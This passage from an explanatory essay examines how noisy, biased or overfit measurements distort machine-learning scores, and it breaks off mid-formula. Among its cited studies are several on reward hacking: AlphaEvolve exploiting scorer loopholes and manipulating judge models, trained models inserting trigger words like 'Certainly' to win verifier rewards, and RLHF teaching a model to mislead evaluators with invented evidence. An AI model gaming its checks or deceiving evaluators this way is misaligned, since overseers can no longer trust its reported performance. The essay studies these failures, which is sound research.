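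Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, but the next ten flips would reveal the difference. When they asked 40 annotators about each picture, average approval was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only $3.6\pm1.5$ points of the $11.7\pm1.0$ point drop in the models' scores remained unexplained. Much of the drop thus came from an optimizer's curse in the choice of pictures.

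Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison, because the public leaderboard and the hidden final ranking use different parts of the same test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study by Roelofs and colleagues, which found that the public ranking predicted the private one very well.

One exception was a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic about public leaderboards, but it highlights the contests with the largest average gaps, which show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

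Tests of recent AI systems can be much smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With only 100 tasks, the bound for many models gives a margin of 25 points, even if all 10,000 systems had been fixed in advance. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but measuring it would require new tasks. For language models, a lower score on a new version of a public test would also be harder to interpret, because their training text may have contained the old questions.

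### Why rankings often survive

A ranking depends on the differences between models' scores, and much of what changes a score cancels out in a difference. If the new pictures are harder for every model, all the scores fall and the order can stay the same. Chance in the choice of test examples also cancels out where it affects the models alike. Suppose two models are truly 80% and 82% accurate and the engineers test both on the same 500 examples. If the models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is larger than the true difference of 2 points. If exactly one model is right on 6% of the examples, and both are right or both wrong on the rest, the standard deviation is 1.1 points.

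The models in these studies also differed widely in accuracy. On the old ImageNet test they ranged from 21% to 83%, so luck could not plausibly have reordered most of them. The order did change among models with nearly equal scores. On the new test, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first. A stable ranking is also of limited use to a factory that needs 95% accuracy, because the factory needs to know the score itself.

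Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a more precise pattern after training over 3,000 models and testing them on pairs of distributions. They converted each accuracy to its probit, the number of standard deviations below which a normal distribution has that share of its values. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the two accuracies of many different models lay close to a straight line:

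$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}})+b.$$

The results of Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show what the conversion does. The last column is a calculation from their figures.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
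| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The models all fell by nearly the same amount on the probit scale, although the better ones seem far more robust when the drop is measured in percentage points.

The line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on several new versions of CIFAR-10 and on the new ImageNet test. It also held for satellite images from later years. When Miller and colleagues changed the hyperparameters, trained for longer or added more examples of the same kind, models moved along the line. The bounds based on the distance between distributions would have allowed far more scatter.

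The line did not appear everywhere. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals' slides scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The line was also absent with some kinds of artificial noise and with one way of splitting a set of wildlife photographs. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found more datasets without a clear line.

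*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stayed curved, even on the probit scale, for datasets with spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the label only in some of the data. An unintended rule can score well in these cases, so the line is least dependable where the factory would most need it, for instance if its model had learned to flag oil. Drawing the line also requires labelled examples from the new source.

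### Program search against a fixed scorer

So far the candidates have had no influence on the examples used to score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which the candidates produce what the scorer judges. The system, AlphaEvolve, keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a fixed scoring program runs the new versions and grades what they construct, and the best go on to the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of 67 mathematical problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest.

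Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the scorer instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked only finitely many points for a condition that should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer tests only a thousand points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them.

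They designed some scorers to block such solutions in advance. In a search for polygons with many equal distances between corners, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that a program couldn't improve its score by placing corners almost on top of each other. In a search for cylinders that all touch, they required the contacts to lie within a limited region, because a program might otherwise have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel.

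Scorers that contained a cheap language model had different flaws. In one game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The search found ways of asking that made the model reveal the function, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could do this. The researchers had to restrict the model to yes-or-no answers.

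In a logic puzzle worth up to 110 dollars, cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to rules. The search soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only 83 dollars on average because the models misunderstood the questions. Later programs exploited this flawed scoring and earned the full 110 dollars by manipulating the models into dropping their roles.

A search can also fail to generalise even when the scorer is correct on every case it tests. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n\times n$ grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. When $n$ is a perfect square, the answer is $n+2\sqrt n-3$, or 2,112 tiles for the $2025\times2025$ grid in the contest. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked for every $n$ but scored it only on perfect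 squares. The search found programs that were optimal on all perfect squares, but the one whose results they plotted was inconsistent for other values of $n$. Testing it on more perfect squares would not have revealed this.

### Which lessons apply to neural networks

In a search over separate settings with independent errors, we can estimate how inflated the winning score will be from the number of candidates. It will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high for 100 equally good settings and 3.9 for 10,000. The number of possible parameter settings in a neural network doesn't give us a similarly useful estimate. The network's training accuracy corresponds to the winner's 84.5%, and it can be perfect whether the network has learned a pattern or memorised noise. In both cases, engineers should distrust the optimised score and test the result on fresh data, but a large search doesn't imply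 that a network will do badly on that data.

Inductive bias accounts for much of this difference. When the engineers keep the highest-scoring of 100 settings, nothing steers the choice between settings that score alike, whereas training strongly favours networks that generalise over others that fit the training examples equally well. AlphaEvolve also has a bias, because it searches among programs that a language model writes. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this may favour simple, structured solutions, since many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code. AlphaEvolve still found loopholes, some of which presumably also had short descriptions.

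More data reduces the noise in the score in both settings. In a network it also changes which solution training finds, as Fan and colleagues saw when they compared networks trained on 60 and 60,000 digits. AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because Georgiev and colleagues got programs that generalised better by showing the system its earlier solutions only for small $n$. This limited the examples the system had when writing programs, which is different from scoring the programs on fewer cases.

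*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives three reasons a trained model falls short of its stated objective: the best available model may be imperfect, the sample is finite, and training may stop before it finds the best model. A larger sample directly addresses only the second. The paper treats the gap between the stated objective and the intended one as a separate problem.

A list of welding currents contains no knowledge of welding, but a network may already have been trained on other data. This prior training sometimes changes how the network behaves on new inputs. Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch on wildlife photographs, but the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures. For the tissue slides, prior training didn't make results at the new hospital any more predictable. In AlphaEvolve, people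 supply some of the prior knowledge, and including expert advice in the instructions almost always led to significantly better results.

Where the inputs come from matters more. The weld model's training photographs come from the production line, so a flaw in the gauge matters about as often as the welds that trigger it occur. A system that generates its own candidates can find flaws that would rarely show up by chance. Suppose one hospital plan in a million gets an undeserved excellent score. A search through 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search through ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Warnings about strong optimisation therefore apply more directly to AlphaEvolve, or to a network trained by rewarding its own outputs, than to one that learns from fixed labelled photographs.

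Self-generated data also has an advantage, because a scorer that can grade any output lets engineers test on as many new cases as they want. They still have to choose the right cases, as the tiling problem shows. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scorers that reflect the intended mathematics and to turn results on a finite test set into general statements.

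More data from the same source does not correct a systematic error in the score, whether the engineers are choosing a current or training a network. If the measurement of each option $x$ has a systematic error $b(x)$, the sample average converges to $f(x)+b(x)$, and the search converges to the minimum of that sum. Suppose one welding current produces 10% faulty welds and another 12%, but the gauge misses a third of the faults at the second current, so the measured rate there is 8%. With 100 welds from each, the engineers would choose the worse current about 70% of the time. With 10,000 from each, they would choose it practically every time.

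Detecting such an error requires checking the best-scoring result by a different method. Georgiev and colleagues searched for polynomials with a scorer that tested a limited number of points, then tested the results on a finer grid. For one geometric construction, they used two other AI systems to produce a proof that a computer could verify.

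## Experiments with noisy and biased measurements

If the factory's gauge misreads welds at random, every good model's held-out score falls, but the best model usually still scores highest. A worse model can score highest if the gauge always misreads the same kind of weld. Researchers have studied both kinds of error in image classifiers and language models, and a short calculation explains much of what they found.

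### How random errors change a score

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on a share $a$ of welds, and the gauge gives the wrong label with probability $\eta$, whatever the weld looks like. The model agrees with the gauge when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

$$s=(1-\eta)a+\eta(1-a)=\eta+(1-2\eta)a.$$

If the gauge's error rate $\eta$ is 10%, a model that is 98% accurate scores 88.4%, and one that is 95% accurate scores 86%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, but the order stays the same, as it does whenever $\eta$ is below one half. At one half every model scores 50%, and above it the worst model scores highest. Engineers who know $\eta$ can also recover the true 98% from the measured 88.4%.

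No model can predict random errors, so the formula also gives the maximum score a model can achieve in the long run, $1-\eta$, which is 90% here. A model that scored 95% on a large test set would have to have learned a pattern in some of the gauge's errors.

### A gauge that misses faults under paint

Now suppose that 4% of the welds are painted and faulty, and the gauge passes all of them. On the other 96% it errs at random 5% of the time. An accurate model, right about every weld, agrees with the gauge on 95% of those 96% and on none of the painted faults. A copying model passes every painted weld and is right about the rest, so it also matches the gauge on the painted faults. Their scores are

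$$0.96\times0.95=91.2\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.96\times0.95+0.04=95.2\%.$$

The copying model scores four points higher than the accurate model, even though it is wrong about 4% of welds and the accurate model is wrong about none. The two models differ only on painted faults, where the gauge's label always matches the copying model's output, so the accurate model cannot score higher on any sample of welds. Training on the gauge's labels also favours the copying model, whose rule may be easier to learn because a model that passes every painted weld does not need to detect faults under paint.

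The engineers might try to check the gauge by reading each weld twice. Random errors would make the two readings differ on about 9.1% of welds. If the engineers assumed that all the gauge's errors were random, they would conclude that it errs on 4.8% of welds and that a perfect model should score 95.2%, which is the copying model's score. Taking the majority of three readings would cut the random errors from 5% to 0.7%. Both models' scores would rise, but the copying model would still be four points ahead, at 99.3% against 95.3%.

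### Training on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random error in its training labels a network can tolerate. For every correctly labelled picture, they added up to 100 randomly labelled ones, then tested the network on correctly labelled pictures. In the hardest test on handwritten digits, about 10 of the 100 random labels were correct by chance, since there are ten digits. About 11 of every 101 labels were therefore correct, while each wrong digit appeared about 10 times. The best network still reached 91% accuracy.

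A network trained on ten random labels for each correct one reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, a network's five best guesses included the correct label 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the errors largely cancel out because random labels within a batch push the parameters in conflicting directions, while correct labels push them the same way. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust. Training still needed more correct labels when a larger share of the labels were random. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

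In another test, the researchers made some wrong labels more common than others. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

With enough data, a network tends to learn the most common label for each kind of input it can recognise, and so to copy an error only where it is more common than the correct label. The overall error rate matters much less. In the hardest digit test, about 89% of the labels were wrong and the network still learned the digits. The gauge is wrong on only 8.8% of welds, but it is wrong about every painted fault, so a network that can recognise paint would learn to pass painted faults.

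### Memorised errors and a change of source

Rolnick and colleagues used test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that random errors can do more damage when the source changes. They trained networks until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

In one experiment, networks had to separate coloured digits below five from the rest. Colour predicted the label better in the training data than in data from a new source. When few labels were wrong, the networks that did better on the original source also did better on the new one, as in the straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues reported. When many labels were wrong, the relation reversed, so choosing the network that scored best on the original source gave poor results on the new one.

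The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures, using data with a label-error probability of 50% and a strong link between geographic region and label. The relation was again negative among networks that had memorised every wrong label. It stayed positive, but was weaker than with clean labels, among networks that had not fitted all the labels, for example because training stopped early.

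The features that determine the class can't account for a wrong label, so a network has to use irrelevant features of that particular example to reproduce it. These have little effect on new examples from the original source but can change many answers when the source changes. More data can make this worse because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with 20% of labels flipped, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original source and lowered it on the new one. However, they chose each change of source to work against the weights the model had learned, and the effect weakened as they made the change work less strongly against them.

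### Random and systematic errors in rewards

More recent experiments concern language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. On average, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

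$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If both rates equal $\eta$, $J$ is $1-2\eta$, the same factor that shrank the gaps between the weld models. Theory predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive and collapse when it is negative.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, and many of the studies fit this prediction. In one, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when the rewards on 30% were reversed. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, and the theory predicts only a delay.

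In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a correct verifier with errors they designed and added. After 500 training steps, they tested the models on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the same random sampling throughout.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
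|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

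Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay training without much effect on the final result. That describes Qwen well, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when half its right answers went unrewarded, so a delay can lower final performance when the length of the run is fixed.

Wrongly rejecting one kind of correct answer did little harm, because the models learned to avoid that kind. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

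Wrongly accepting a recognisable kind of answer was much worse. When answers containing "Certainly" earned a reward, the models put the word in front of mostly correct working. Soon almost every answer earned the reward, right or wrong, and the models learned little from further training. When answers containing "python" earned it, the models wrote imitation code and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

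To predict which would happen, the researchers used the correct verifier to measure how much better or worse than average the answers containing a phrase were, which they call the phrase's conditional advantage. The outcome also depends on how often the model uses the phrase before training. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same slightly negative advantage. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the first outputs, and rewarding it led the model to repeat the question's instructions and get almost nothing right. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

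The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. When the researchers halved the range of near misses it accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right value, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training ended with a worse result. The errors were artificial and the task was simple, and real verifiers may have several flaws at once.

### Wrong labels in test sets

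Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for naturally occurring label errors in ten common datasets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that a trained network confidently contradicted. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged a sample. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels across the datasets were wrong, and about 6% in the ImageNet set commonly used for testing. Most of the errors were systematic, such as confusing similar classes, rather than random.

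Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but nearly reversed their ranking on the pictures whose labels had been corrected. On those pictures, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that the larger models had learned more of the labellers' systematic errors.

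Some reversal was likely in any case, because a prediction can't match both the original label and the corrected one. A model that reproduces more of the wrong labels therefore has fewer chances to be right. The choice of pictures may also have contributed to the reversal. The corrected set contained only pictures where most workers preferred the label suggested by the algorithm, which used the predictions of a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

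Still, the result shows how a few systematic errors can stay hidden in an average. Pictures with corrected labels made up about 3% of the test set after the researchers removed pictures with no clear label. If that share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original ones.

For language models, the label is often the output of a checking program. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 mathematics answers that a checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, often written in an unexpected format or notation. Another audit tested four configurations of common checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, so a model's score can depend heavily on which checker its makers use.

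A language model used as the checker can have a higher error rate on wrong answers than on right ones, the reverse of a rule-based checker. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The experiment on sums suggests that accepting wrong answers is the greater danger in training, if the model being trained can learn what triggers the errors.

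### A student and its weaker teacher

A teacher's errors are neither random nor chosen by an experimenter. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a stronger model learns from a weaker one. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels alone. They then compared this student with the same large model trained on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. The share of the gap that the student recovered is

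$$\text{recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

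A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned much from other text. It may already be able to tell a positive review from a negative one, so the labels only need to indicate which distinction matters. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, they act like random errors. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The researchers also added a term to the loss that favoured the student's confident answers where these disagreed with the teacher's. This raised the recovered share to nearly 80% in the language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student. The term would presumably also strengthen any misconception the student held confidently.

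Copying becomes more likely when the student can predict the mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model trained on large amounts of human writing may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. Their experiments may therefore be easier than the problem they were meant to represent, in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem also rules out a guarantee that such a system will learn to answer honestly.

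Later results fit this account. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gained more from teachers whose knowledge differed from their own. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which would make such teachers harder to find.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tried the opposite case, using a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy over five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were meant to be wrong. A standard correction for random errors failed even when it used the true error rates. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original references were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. Experiments of this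 kind can therefore overstate how well models tolerate errors.

In another study in the survey, a model's performance fell below its starting point with language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate, and improved with judges that were at least 92% accurate. These thresholds probably depend on the kinds of mistakes the judges made, so they may not hold elsewhere.

### Higher scores from random rewards

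Training can also raise a score when the labels contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers, or just the expected format, also raised accuracy.

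Random rewards don't favour right answers over wrong ones, so the gain must come from somewhere else. It may come from clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the probability of an output. Clipping can favour outputs that are already common, and Qwen already often used code-like reasoning, which tended to give right answers. If so, training produced the gain by making Qwen reason this way more often.

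Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a newer test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and also attributes the gains to training that activates memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

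Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, instead of questions, with rewards assigned by coin toss. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, some runs raised the model's held-out accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The instruction apparently elicited a useful way of answering that some of the random updates then reinforced.

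Whichever explanation is right, a higher held-out score after training doesn't show that the reward measured the intended behaviour. Researchers can test this by running the same training with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain.

### Feedback that rewards persuasion

Human verdicts are also measurements, and people make systematic mistakes when they have little time to check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. This method rewards a model for answers that people, or a model trained on their preferences, rate highly.

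The researchers used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with correct answers that the human evaluators didn't see. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and compared the verdicts on outputs from before and after training. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programs.

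The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Its programs were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests even when they were wrong. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but some kinds of mistake were harder for evaluators to notice, and outputs with those mistakes earned more reward than outputs with obvious ones. If the researchers had used only the evaluators' verdicts as the held-out score, they would have recorded an improvement.

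Automated judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained against a judge that accepted answers with a typical opening phrase. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another case, a model that scored each step of the reasoning provided the reward. When researchers reworded the responses, 43% of the gain disappeared, because the scoring model had been rewarding the wording as well as the logic.

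A better judge helps in some cases. When models learned to answer medical questions, a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. However, other judges who compared the answers without the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of questions, which suggests that the criteria were flawed too.

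### Checks that expose systematic error

A second measurement can expose an error like the gauge's if it doesn't share that error, even if it is less accurate in other ways. Suppose the factory has an X-ray machine that errs at random on 10% of welds, painted or not. Against its readings, the accurate model scores 90% and the copying model 86.8%, so the accurate model correctly ranks first. The X-ray machine makes more mistakes overall than the gauge (10% against 8.8%), but neither model can raise its score by predicting them.

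Buying several instruments of the same kind would not help, since paint would affect them all. Language-model judges often have this problem. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimated that nine leading judges together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

The engineers could instead cut open a random sample of 200 welds, of which about eight would be painted faults. The accurate model would be right about all 200 and the copying model about 192. If the engineers already have both models, they can save effort by cutting open only welds on which the two disagree, and the accurate model would be right each time. If the two models were equally likely to be right about these welds, the chance of the same one being right about all of the first six would be about 3%, so six welds would already be fairly strong evidence.

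Looking only at disagreements can miss errors that both models share, and finding those requires a random sample. Northcutt and colleagues had experts spend 67 seconds on each label, compared with five seconds for the online workers. The experts also examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

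Trusted labels can also help in training, though a small number may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifiers with the correct one. For errors that had only limited progress, using the correct verifier once every ten steps mostly restored normal learning. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the correct verifier every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

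## Experiments that test which rule was learned

Cutting open the welds on which two models disagree shows which model is right. A similar check can show which rule a single model follows. Suppose a model agrees with the gauge on nearly every held-out photograph, but the engineers suspect that it flags oil instead of cracks. They can test it on photographs of sound welds on oily plates and cracked welds on clean ones. A model that detects cracks will flag only the cracked welds, while one that detects oil will flag only the sound welds.

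In most experiments on learned rules, researchers write down the intended rule and at least one rival that fits the training examples, build inputs on which the rules give different answers, and record what the model does. These inputs can separate rules that an ordinary held-out score can't. Suppose a crack detector passes a sound, oily weld 95% of the time and an oil detector passes it 5% of the time. If the model being tested passes one such weld, the odds that it is a crack detector rather than an oil detector rise by a factor of 19. Three independent passes raise them by a factor of almost 7,000. The weakness of this design is that it tests only for rivals the researchers have thought of.

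### Training the same model again

Training the same model several times can reveal rival rules that nobody has specified in advance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They kept the data and training procedure fixed and changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and other random choices in training. The resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a specific requirement.

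D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test. The factory engineers could apply them by scoring the model separately on oily and clean welds, testing it on photographs taken under a new lamp, or editing oil into a photograph and checking whether the model's output changes. The last kind gives the most direct evidence of which rule the model learned, because the two photographs differ only in the oil.

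If the retrained models disagree, that is a sign of underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict between the held-out score and the intended behaviour. Their example of such a conflict is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model with the best possible held-out score had to use them, and retraining with another seed would give the same fault. If the engineers' ten retrained models diverge on oily welds, the examples did not determine how a model treats those welds, but if all ten agree, they may all have learned to flag oil.

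Different seeds don't always produce noticeably different models. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several models together and penalised them for responding to the same features. For an input $x$, the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The penalty for two models is

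$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is 1 when both respond to the same change in the picture and 0 when the changes they respond to are at right angles. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural pictures, such as flickers in isolated pixels. Without it, the models could satisfy the first penalty and still give the same answer on every real photograph.

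On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different visual clues. Choosing between such models requires information from outside those examples, such as validation data from another source or an expert's knowledge of the task. Teney and colleagues conclude that a held-out score can't identify the best model for a new source without further assumptions. One such assumption would be the straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on old and new data, but it fails on some datasets.

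### The coin at the end of the level

A system that takes many actions can skilfully follow the wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

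This goal misgeneralisation was possible because getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level. Moving the coin rules out only the intended goal. The agent's behaviour fits both reaching the end of the level and always moving right, and telling them apart would require levels with a different shape.

### Predicting preferences from training history

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which goal a different training history would produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this in small mazes. Each agent saw a picture of the maze and earned a point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach the object. Some agents trained on one goal, and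 others trained on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no points.

An agent trained on red crosses could have learned to seek crosses, red things or objects in general. Brown and Young put each of their 298 trained agents in mazes with two objects, such as a blue cross and a red ring, and recorded which it reached first, if either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some with shapes absent from training.

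The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object one score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. When near-ties were left out, the agent preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.7% of cases. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross, for example, mostly sought crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

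Brown and Young explain these preferences with a small model of training. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape, and gives the object the value

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot S w .$$

The ten numbers in $w$ are the latent variables, which stand for what the agent has come to value and change as it trains. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It sets how quickly agents come to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. When an agent meets objects $a$ and $b$, its predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is

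$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict what a training history will produce, the researchers start from a common $w$ and adjust it step by step to make the first goal more likely, then continue from there with the second goal. If $w$ starts at zero and there is no distractor, full training on a goal $\phi_g$ gives any object the value

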